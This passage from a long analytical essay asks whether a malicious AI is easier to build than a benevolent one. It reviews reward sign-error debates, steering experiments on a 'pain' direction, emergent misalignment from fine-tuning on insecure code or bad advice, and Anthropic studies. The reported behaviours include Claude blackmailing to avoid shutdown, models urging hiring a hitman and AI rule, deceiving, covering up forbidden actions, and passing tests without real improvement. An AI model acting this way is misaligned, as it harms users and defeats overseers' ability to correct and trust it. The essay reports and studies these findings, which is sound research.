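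Dach, in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*, argued that a sign error becomes obvious very early in training, and that most such errors would not produce malice anyway. If a website sorted comments in the wrong order, the worst-rated ones would appear first. But if it counted each upvote as a downvote, comments that nobody had voted on would rise to the top, which is odd but not the opposite of what the designers wanted. Similarly, if an AI had a built-in reward for trying new strategies, reversing it would probably just leave the AI stuck.

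Dach also denied that anyone could get human values slightly wrong by accident. Dach argued that getting close would take so much precision that only a self-correcting method could do it, and that this method would correct the remaining errors too. This directly challenges Tomasik's curve, since it implies that few projects would be in the dangerous middle. But it assumes that the correcting process works. At OpenAI, human feedback was the correcting process, and the bug made every correction push the model in the wrong direction.

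Gwern, another LessWrong writer, was more worried about systems that continue to learn after release. A programmer might reverse the meaning of a database setting without updating every program that used it, and a system that had worked well for months would start doing the opposite of its job. Anirandis replied that careful developers would have tools to catch this. Gwern answered that many organisations have such tools, careful developers and automated tests, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once. Anirandis eventually came to think that developers would probably notice a reversal before release, but still worried about one afterwards.

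Shah thought a reversed AI was unlikely to hide its new goal until it was too late to stop it, because an AI takes time to learn the skills it needs for deception, and its behavior would reveal the goal first. He allowed that this might not hold if the AI already had its capabilities when developers gave it the goal.

Developers of language models now do something partly like this, as OpenAI already did in 2019. They train a model on a huge amount of text, then use rewards to shape its behavior. A reversed reward would therefore act on a model that already knew a great deal, possibly including how to deceive people. This weakens Shah's argument but doesn't defeat it, because the model would still acquire the reversed goal gradually, over many rounds of training. GPT-2's new preference was visible in everything it wrote, so anyone reading its output during training would have seen the problem.

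## What trained models represent of suffering and malice

Developers of language models train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting it slightly after each prediction so that the right word would have been more likely. Arguments about how long a goal takes to describe assume that a designer has to write down concepts such as pain and kindness, but these developers don't. The network will continue "She touched the stove and" better if it has learned that stoves can be hot, that burns hurt and that people pull away from what hurts them. It will continue a novel better if it can tell a character who is comforting a friend from one who is mocking him.

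Models learn the concepts of suffering and malice as a by-product of training. Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, an essay on whether human values are especially hard for an AI to learn, gives the example of programs that learn to judge whether English sentences are valid. Even this simple task leads them to build an internal picture of many of the world's regularities. A designer who starts from a trained network therefore gets a concept of suffering without extra work, whatever they intend to do with it. If premises 1 and 2 require only the concept, sentience gives no reason to expect either kind of AI to be harder to make.

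### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a genie that understands its owner's wishes perfectly but doesn't care about them. He was answering people who doubt that AI is dangerous, who sometimes argue that a machine clever enough to threaten anyone would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. Programmers have to give an AI its goals while it is still too simple to help them work out what they want, and it will keep pursuing those goals as written even after it can understand what they meant. Matthew Barnett (2023) revisits Bensinger's argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

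The argument applies to malice as well. Knowing exactly how agony affects people gives a genie no more reason to cause it than to prevent it, so malice would have to come from something else.

Sotala thinks some of the thought experiments behind this worry are unrealistic. In one, engineers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala accepts Richard Loosemore's criticism that an AI which misunderstood people so badly would have failed much simpler tests, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one.

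This led Sotala to separate two claims. The first is that an indifferent AI can be dangerous, which he expects most people to accept. The second is that giving an AI the right values is so difficult that even careful engineers may fail. He used to argue for the second claim, but now defends only a weaker version, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

One reason he gives is that values can be interpreted in different ways. An AI may share people's values in every test and still apply them differently to new cases, because it lacks the needs that shaped them. One commenter he quotes suggests that an AI, which has no use for meat, might come to value cows' lives as highly as human ones. If values are this open to interpretation, a friendly AI can go wrong in more ways than a tormentor, which can rely on the concept of agony because people dispute it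 less.

Sotala also describes someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until quite late in life that people cried only to win sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, but did not realise that the pain was real until a partner was crying in their arms. A sadist with the same belief would have thought that crying victims were only pretending to suffer. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that someone can predict people well without the concept that premises 1 and 2 require.

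The dispute reopened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Barnett argued that people at MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and to get an AI to maximise it. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, so he concluded that the first problem was easier than they had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of human values makes it hard to shape an AI's preferences, not its predictions, a point he repeated in his later note on the Outcome Pump.

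A commenter on Barnett's post suggested measuring how complex a goal is for a system that already has a good model of the world. If *M* is that model, this measure is *K*(*V*|*M*), the length of the shortest program that computes human values *V* with access to *M*. In the earlier example, *V* took ten million bits to write out and suffering, *S*, took 10,000. Suppose that *M*'s outputs are always correct, and that 2,000 bits are enough for a program that describes an outcome to *M* and queries either how good it is or how much suffering it contains. Then *K*(*V*|*M*) and *K*(*S*|*M*) are both at most 2,000 bits, so the malicious AI loses most of its advantage.

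But *M* has to score outcomes correctly. One critic of Barnett's remarked that calling a random phone number and asking what is good also takes very few bits. Others thought this unfair, because a language model inside an AI would have the AI's information about the situation, which a stranger would lack. Still, an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may well find one that *M* has scored wrongly, and such mistakes matter more for a friendly AI than for a tormentor.

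The optimistic essay *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) treats it as a paradigm shift that people can now convey their intentions to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago. That answers Barnett's first problem, but not Yudkowsky's. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a reason to think that progress on one helps with the other. He accepts the genie argument, but thinks it matters how early a system learns a concept. Natural selection could not have made people want to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of their genes), because nobody had that concept until recently. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. If he is right, the same is presumably true of cruelty, which models also learn about early.

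### A direction for pain

Researchers can look for these concepts inside a model. As a model reads a sentence, its state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, wrote 200 sentences, half of them about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half were controls, including sentences about fear, anger and painless bodily sensations. If *h* is the model's state at the end of a sentence, the direction they looked for is

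*v* = (average *h* for pain) − (average *h* for controls).

They then removed the parts of *v* along which the control sentences themselves varied most.

They found such a direction in all 25 open models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. In naturally worded sentences held back for testing, one about pain scored higher than a control in 91 to 100 per cent of random pairs. Models trained only to predict text did about as well as models trained further as assistants, so the concept seems to come from the text. This test is easy by itself, since simple tables of word associations reached 84 to 88 per cent.

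Sentences about painless injuries were a harder test. On a standardised scale, they scored between −0.4 and +0.3, while pain sentences scored about +0.7 to +0.9. In every model, painless injuries scored below pain but above the other controls, so injury raises the score, though much less than felt pain does. A sadistic AI would need this distinction, because without it the AI would only be tracking injury. However, the sentences stated outright that nobody felt pain, so a model could pass this test without being able to tell whether a crab feels anything.

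Tagliabue and colleagues also measured the direction in 420 short conversations, just before the model replied. It averaged +0.43 when users insulted, manipulated or threatened the model, but −0.60 when users described their own suffering, which was lower than in ordinary conversations (−0.35). It was lowest when users had complaints such as a migraine or a broken arm. The directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern, so the models did represent these users' distress. Both a sadist and a friend need a concept of other people's pain, but this direction seems to respond more to the speaker's own pain.

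*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found some support for this pattern in the early and middle layers of the models it tested, but evidence against it in the late layers. Ferrara had models complete neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" while he strengthened the direction. At the two higher doses, words such as "guilty" and "worthless" appeared in nine or ten out of ten completions, but words for physical pain never appeared. "Pain" may therefore be too specific a name for what the direction represents, and something like self-reproach might fit as well.

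The models could not report the state either, so asking a model what it represents is evidently a poor way to find out. Ferrara strengthened the direction during neutral tasks, then asked the models whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy.

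Strengthening the direction changed what models did as well as what they wrote. Tagliabue and colleagues offered fine-tuned Qwen models buttons that would supposedly delete a user's photographs, another model's weights or the model's own weights. The models chose these buttons in 51 to 94 per cent of trials with the direction added, and in 0 to 5 per cent without it. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting the photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It chose deletion in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction, and in 16 to 29 per cent under a direction for sadness.

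In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified representations of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a similar effect. When they strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from 22 to 72 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Anthropic's summary of the work, published under the same title, suggests that models may imitate human psychology because training pushes them to act like a character with human traits.

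This makes it harder to separate what a model knows from what it is inclined to do. Models learn about distress from writing in which distressed people often behave badly, so the concept may also prompt some of that behaviour. But the behaviour isn't malice, since the steered models were also willing to delete themselves, and Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction mainly disrupts harm avoidance.

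These experiments also do not show that models suffer. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the research on Claude, accepts that the representations influence the model's output, but finds no sign that these representations reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

### Which beings models credit with minds

A model may represent pain well and still be wrong about who can feel it. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a questionnaire about the minds of various beings and things, scored from 0 to 10. The models' average scores were 7.00 for humans, 4.04 for other animals, 2.17 for themselves and 1.88 for technology. A sample of 500 people gave technology almost the same score, 1.86, but scored other animals higher, at 6.25.

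The researchers then suppressed the effects of safety training in the models. The models' score for animals rose to 5.59 and their score for themselves to 4.77, but their performance on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs hardly changed. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues strengthened a direction associated with claims to be conscious. Animals then scored 7.54 and technology 6.82, while the score for humans was still about 7.

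The score for technology was 1.88 or 6.82 depending on an adjustment that left social reasoning intact. A system with a settled theory of what has a mind would not vary this way. These models seem to have learned how people talk about minds, and training affects which way of talking they adopt. That is enough for them to have the concept of sentience, but it is well short of a theory of what is sentient.

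*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Larger models were more confident that humans are sentient, and larger Qwen models were more confident that they are not sentient themselves. The researchers searched the models' internal states for a hidden belief that they are sentient and found no reliable evidence of one. This conflicts with the earlier lie-detector experiment, in which models that denied being conscious registered as lying. Even if the models' denials are sincere, they could be wrong.

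Models also use such judgements differently from people. In the dilemmas about whom to prioritise in *Speciesism in AI* (2025), human participants chose a human over a chimpanzee whatever the mental abilities of each, but models often chose the one with greater abilities, even when it was the chimpanzee. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports that the same research found that models recognise statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemn them. This looks like the genie, which knows but does not care, although a model that declines to condemn a statement in a test may act differently when it has tools to use.

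This matters more for a friendly AI than for a malicious one, because a malicious AI can target only humans, and models reliably attribute minds to humans. The judgements that change with training are about animals and software, where a friendly AI could most easily overlook someone who suffers.

### Malice in motives, roles and surveys

A sadistic AI needs a concept of suffering but not one of malice. The concept of malice matters mainly if a developer tries to make an AI malicious by telling it to be, because the result would then depend on how the model represents malice.

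*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Google's Gemma 4 12B rated how far various motives explained the doctor's decision to report him or keep quiet. Just before each rating, the researchers also read the motive from the model's internal state, using a simple classifier for each motive. They had trained the classifiers on 70 everyday events, each told in four versions that differed only in why the person acted. They put the ratings and the classifier readings on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

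When the doctor went to the authorities, intent to harm scored 0.16 internally and 0.01 in the rating, a difference that could easily be chance. Concern for others scored much higher in the rating (0.75) than internally (0.08). The model represented little intent to harm, so the rating doesn't seem to have left out a suspicion of malice.

The model did have the concept, though. When the story stated that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people explained his conduct in their own words, and 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of the model's answers. After the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent.

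"Underrepresent" here means to represent less than people do. The characters are fictional, so nobody can say whether people were right to suspect them. Wu and Shi looked inside only one model. A reading near zero means their classifier found little malice, but the model could represent malice in a form the classifier missed. Nine other models gave similarly charitable ratings, but the ratings alone don't show whether the cause is the same.

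Acting a part is a different test. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model listed the ways in which each performance departed from the character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the total of these deductions, *D*ₘ is the largest, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The difference between paragons and villains is worth about one extra point of deduction. Models did worst with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and often replaced subtle malevolence with crude aggression.

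Most of the fall in scores came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish without being malevolent. Scores fell only another 0.09 between egoists and villains, so the models' difficulty is largely with selfishness. A shortage of examples does not easily explain this. Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the full collection, but egoists made up 27.5 per cent, more than paragons, and models still played egoists worse than paragons. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. However, the judge was also a language model and may itself be wrong about how villains behave.

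The most direct evidence that training is responsible comes from surveys. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by having them answer social-science questions as particular kinds of people. The models tended to give kinder or more socially approved answers than real respondents. On questions about avoiding harm, their average "win rate" was 0.569, where 0.5 would mean they were no more benevolent than people. Versions of Qwen2.5 with instruction tuning, which trains a model to act as an assistant, were more benevolent than versions without it at four of the five sizes tested.

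Li and colleagues then rewrote the personas of three models to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. This made the models' answers less benevolent on some subjects, such as how fair the world is. But no model fell below the human average on helping others, avoiding harm or appearing respectable.

Two other results suggest that the models do represent how such people answer, despite this bias. The bias was smaller when Li and colleagues asked a model to predict someone's answer than when they asked it to be that person. They could also correct the bias without retraining, by dividing the probability of each answer by the *α*-th power of its probability with no persona. Suppose a model playing a harsh person gives a kind answer 60 per cent of the time and a harsh one 40 per cent, but with no persona gives them 80 and 20 per cent of the time. With *α* = 0.5, the corrected odds of kind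 to harsh are 0.6/√0.8 to 0.4/√0.2, so the harsh answer becomes more likely, at 57 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, *α* = 0.5 brought all six kinds of bias close to the human average, and *α* = 1 pushed several below it.

The model's own probabilities therefore included the harsher answers, even though a malicious persona didn't bring them out. Wu and Shi's results are less clear. They also tested Gemma before its assistant training and found no more malice in its internal readings, but its ratings were too compressed for a proper comparison. A model's failure to play a villain is weak evidence about how hard it would be to make a malicious AI. The models in these studies had been through training that discourages villainy, and a developer who wanted a malicious AI could omit or reverse that training.

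## How much training makes a model malicious or benevolent

If a trained model already has the concepts of cruelty and kindness, a developer only has to make it act on one or the other, and researchers can measure how much further training this takes. Much of their work studies how models become malicious, because one group discovered by accident that a well-behaved model can do so after very little training on something else.

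### From insecure code to hitmen

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security flaw that nobody mentioned. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, telling one user who was fed up with a husband to consider hiring a hitman, and another that AIs should rule the world. The researchers call this broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per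 cent in GPT-4.1, the newest model they tested, and almost zero in weaker models.

Three control experiments helped to narrow down the cause. Using much the same training method, the researchers trained some models on secure code, some to stop refusing harmful requests, and some on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical, but supplying it for a lesson was helpful rather than treacherous. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model picks up the intent behind the examples as well as their content.

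Training on numbers had a similar effect. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those sequences, leaving out the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. It showed almost no misalignment when the numbers came from a model with no such instruction or one told to be helpful.

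Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misaligned even if it has had no earlier training in how to behave. Betley and colleagues showed this with a Qwen model that had only been trained to predict text. It answered every question with code, so they embedded their questions in the code of a small web application. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the assistant version of the same model did in the same test. After training on secure code, it did not. Safety training could still teach a model a sharp distinction between good and bad assistants, which fine-tuning then reverses, much as the 2019 bug at OpenAI reversed a reward, but the effect can occur without it. Whatever the fine-tuning draws on was probably already in human writing.

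### Why the broad change wins

The coding tasks don't reward a model for recommending hitmen. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise pleasant would also fit the examples, yet training doesn't produce that model. Specialists failed to predict this result in a preregistered survey.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, compares a model trained to give bad advice only about medicine with the broadly misaligned model that ordinary fine-tuning produces. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered medical questions badly about 60 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 per cent of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad advice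 to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. With one part bad advice to twelve parts good, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all of the bad medical advice.

What worked was a penalty for changing anything else. The researchers trained the model to minimise

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is its error on the bad medical examples, *D* is the KL divergence between its answers and the original model's on other subjects, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI had used the same measure to keep GPT-2 close to ordinary language. With a large enough *λ*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrowly bad model is therefore possible, but ordinary training passes it by.

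The researchers first compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency, or how low an error each achieves for a given amount of change to the model. They scaled each set of changes up and down and measured *L* at each size. The general solution had the lower error even when each was at its best size, and it usually needed a smaller change to get there.

The second was stability. If *x* is the change that fine-tuning made, written as a list of numbers, they replaced it with

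*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *εy*,

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. If *y* is as long as *x*, then *x*′ has the same length too, but points in a slightly different direction. With *ε* = 0.6, for example, it is 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*. The narrow solution's error rose faster than the general one's at every level of noise. The researchers also took a model that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and went on training. It drifted back to being bad at everything.

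It is still unclear why a generally bad model should fit examples of bad medical advice better than a model that is bad only about medicine. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical, and its training error is very large when it misses one. The usual training error for an example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the target answer, here the bad advice. If a generally bad model always gives the bad advice a probability of 0.5, its average error is 0.69. A narrowly bad model might give it 0.55 on the 95 per cent of questions that it recognises as medical, but only 0.001 on the rest. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.52, but its average error is also higher, at 0.91, because its error on each missed question is 6.9.

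This explanation may be wrong, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a model in doubt could assume that a question was medical. A less specific explanation is that "be bad" is a simpler rule than "be bad if the subject is medicine", so training finds an effective version of it sooner. The ICLR paper also reports that the general solution has more influence on how a model handles the kind of text it was first trained on, which would make it easier to adjust.

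In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice. They hoped that some schedule would teach the advice equally well with less damage to the model's general conduct, without an added penalty. They found no schedule that clearly did. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

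This evidence compares broad badness with narrow badness, whereas premise 5 compares malice with friendliness. If training favors simple rules, it should also favor "be good" over "be good if the subject is medicine", which would help a developer who wanted a kind model.

### How general the bad behaviour is

The name "emergent misalignment" suggests that a model changes character all at once. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the change is patchier than that and that much of it is predictable. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. For each one they measured how far it was from the fine-tuning data inside the original model, using

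distance = 1 − cos(*a*, *c*),

where *a* is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and *c* is the average state for the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for evilness.

Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Even so, someone who tests a fine-tuned model only on questions that resemble its training data will overestimate how bad it has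 become in general.

Li and colleagues also prompted models to play an evil character. These models were about equally evil across subjects, whereas the fine-tuned models were worst on subjects close to their training data. This counts against the popular idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona, or at least against the idea that the switch is complete.

The format of the examples mattered as much as their subject. Bad advice rewritten as computer code with the same meaning caused much less misalignment. Across all the models and datasets tested, changing the format reduced the effect by about half.

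According to the ICLR paper, models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with the same internal direction for general misalignment, which would be a natural candidate for a "malice" setting. Li and colleagues found a shared direction only among datasets with a similar format. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice even made it more misaligned.

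This direction is especially hard to think of as malice because one of the datasets consists of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on it also produces emergent misalignment, and in a Qwen model its direction had a similarity of 0.80 to the one for dangerous medical advice. The two kinds of example may share something as vague as giving answers that most people would dislike, but they can't have a wish to harm in common.

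In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and left out any test question on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' questions misbehaved in very different ways.

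The eight behaviours include abuse, discrimination, hostility to humans and help with dangerous weapons, but also deception, making things up and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Only some of these involve malice. A model can be sycophantic or invent a reference without any intent to harm. So even a large rise in "misalignment" may include little malice.

Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, for 12 of the 13 datasets, and these models hardly changed. This suggests that the bad answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result with human-written answers. They collected answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted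 ones caused some. New training can overwrite what a model learned before, so part of the effect may come from the model losing its safety training and returning to patterns it learned from ordinary human text. A developer who wanted a malicious model would get that part of the effect without aiming for it, but the model would be losing good behavior more than gaining a bad motive.

### Turning a model back

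Earlier researchers had found that a small amount of good data could undo emergent misalignment. If so, restoring a kind disposition would take as little training as inducing a bad one. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a risky answer and a safe one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Another series started and ended with the safe answers. Throughout the training, they asked the model eight harmless questions and counted its misaligned replies.

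In the initial results, the model became misaligned soon after training on the risky answers began, but 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of misalignment. The model then stayed well behaved even when the researchers tried to make it misaligned again.

The model recovered rapidly largely because the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made them about the same length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a model that had recovered could be corrupted again. They got similar results with medical advice. The original model may have learned partly to associate long answers with one way of behaving and short answers with another, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

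The safe answers still affected the model Rao and colleagues trained, so their finding does not show that good training fails. They also used only one model and relatively small sets of adjustable weights. But the finding weakens any comparison in which the good and bad examples differ in more than goodness. Good advice is often longer than bad advice because it includes reasons and warnings, so this problem probably affects other experiments too.

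### Teaching reasons instead of actions

Anthropic has studied how to make its own models more benevolent. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train Claude not to behave this way. The researchers tested models in three kinds of scenario, which tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases on average.

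Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. The researchers then produced new answers in which the model did the same right thing but also discussed its ethical reasons, and this reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate was about 1 per cent.

Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the rehearsed dilemmas. In the advice conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Nobody tempted the model, and it had no tools to misuse. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this last revision, the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training.

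Another drawback of training on the dilemmas themselves was that it improved the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits, which mainly made the problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

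#### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misconduct. Safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. They now think the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Faced with a company's emails and a threat of shutdown, the model apparently treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do.

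Several results support this. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the name. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Further training with rewards did not undo the improvement, though it might have if rewards had caused the problem.

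The stories are weaker evidence of what caused the problem than of what fixes it, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Still, if Kutasov and colleagues are right, a developer doesn't begin with a neutral model, because science fiction has already inclined it to act like a treacherous machine in situations where machines have power. Part of making the model benevolent is then removing that inclination.

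#### How far good training reaches

Other work suggests that a little training can reduce particular faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on a single processor. The best methods reduced all ten faults significantly, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the half hour covers only one attempt and leaves out the search for a good method. The ten faults also already had public tests, and no set of public tests covers everything a friendly AI would need.

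However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AIs had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames some of these incidents partly on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

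Lindsey's verdict is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that rehearsed good behaviour carried over badly and that reasons carried over better. They warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the character they had taught was not fully the model's own. Seven months later, this problem evidently had no general solution. By contrast, models trained to write insecure code had also given bad marital advice, which nobody had trained them to do.

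### Comparing the two directions

The choice of examples made more difference than whether they were meant to make the model malicious or benevolent. In GPT-4o, 6,000 bad examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 20 per cent. In Claude Sonnet 4, 10,000 good examples lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, which suggests that malice takes much less training. But the set of good advice, a tenth of the size of those 10,000 examples, nearly eliminated the misconduct, which suggests the opposite.

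The two experiments also had different starting points. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to behave well, and a model that gives no misaligned answers on a test can't improve its score. Training on good answers barely changed Domingues and colleagues' control models, but those models had little room to improve, which limits what we can learn from them. Results from models without safety training are more useful here. The Qwen model that had only learned to predict text did become misaligned when Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code, but they didn't try to make it unusually kind.

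We also set a stricter standard for calling a model benevolent than for calling it malicious. A model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time counts as a striking example of misalignment, while a benevolent model has to behave well nearly always. If it does wrong in 1 per cent of tempting situations, and these are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing wrong at least once in a hundred of them. This stricter standard is a reason to expect friendliness to take more work, even if training moves a model equally easily in both directions.

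The most serious problem is that neither experiment was about malice in wedrifid's sense. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Models trained on insecure code were more willing to deceive and did worse on a test of ethical choices in stories. But they usually still refused when a user openly asked for help with something harmful, a request a malicious agent would welcome. Their answers are as crude as a stage villain's, and safety-trained models often have the same fault when they try to play a villain. Claude was not malicious in the blackmail scenarios either. In one transcript, it reasoned that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that being shut down would prevent this, so it treated the harm purely as a means.

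To find out whether a model sought harm for its own sake, researchers would have to see how it behaved when circumstances changed. A sadistic model would look for another way to hurt someone if the first one failed, and would stop targeting a victim that turned out to feel nothing. It would still seek harm when a harmless method served its task equally well. Researchers can't learn any of this from one-off answers to questions about boredom and husbands. A consistent aim to harm might take much more training than a nasty manner does, or this sort of training might not produce it at all.

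To compare the amounts of training fairly, researchers would start with a model that had learned only to predict text. They would train one copy on kind answers and another on cruel answers to the same questions, matched for length and format. They would then test both copies on questions equally far from the training data, score different behaviours separately, and count how many opposite examples it took to reverse each copy's behaviour. If premise 5 holds for training, the cruel copy should change more per example and be harder to reverse.

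Rao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but one of its results suggests the opposite, since the safe answers required smaller adjustments to the model than the risky ones did. However, their model had already been trained as an assistant, which would make it more likely to behave well. The original safe answers were also longer, which might have made the adjustments smaller.

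## Who would build a malicious AI on purpose

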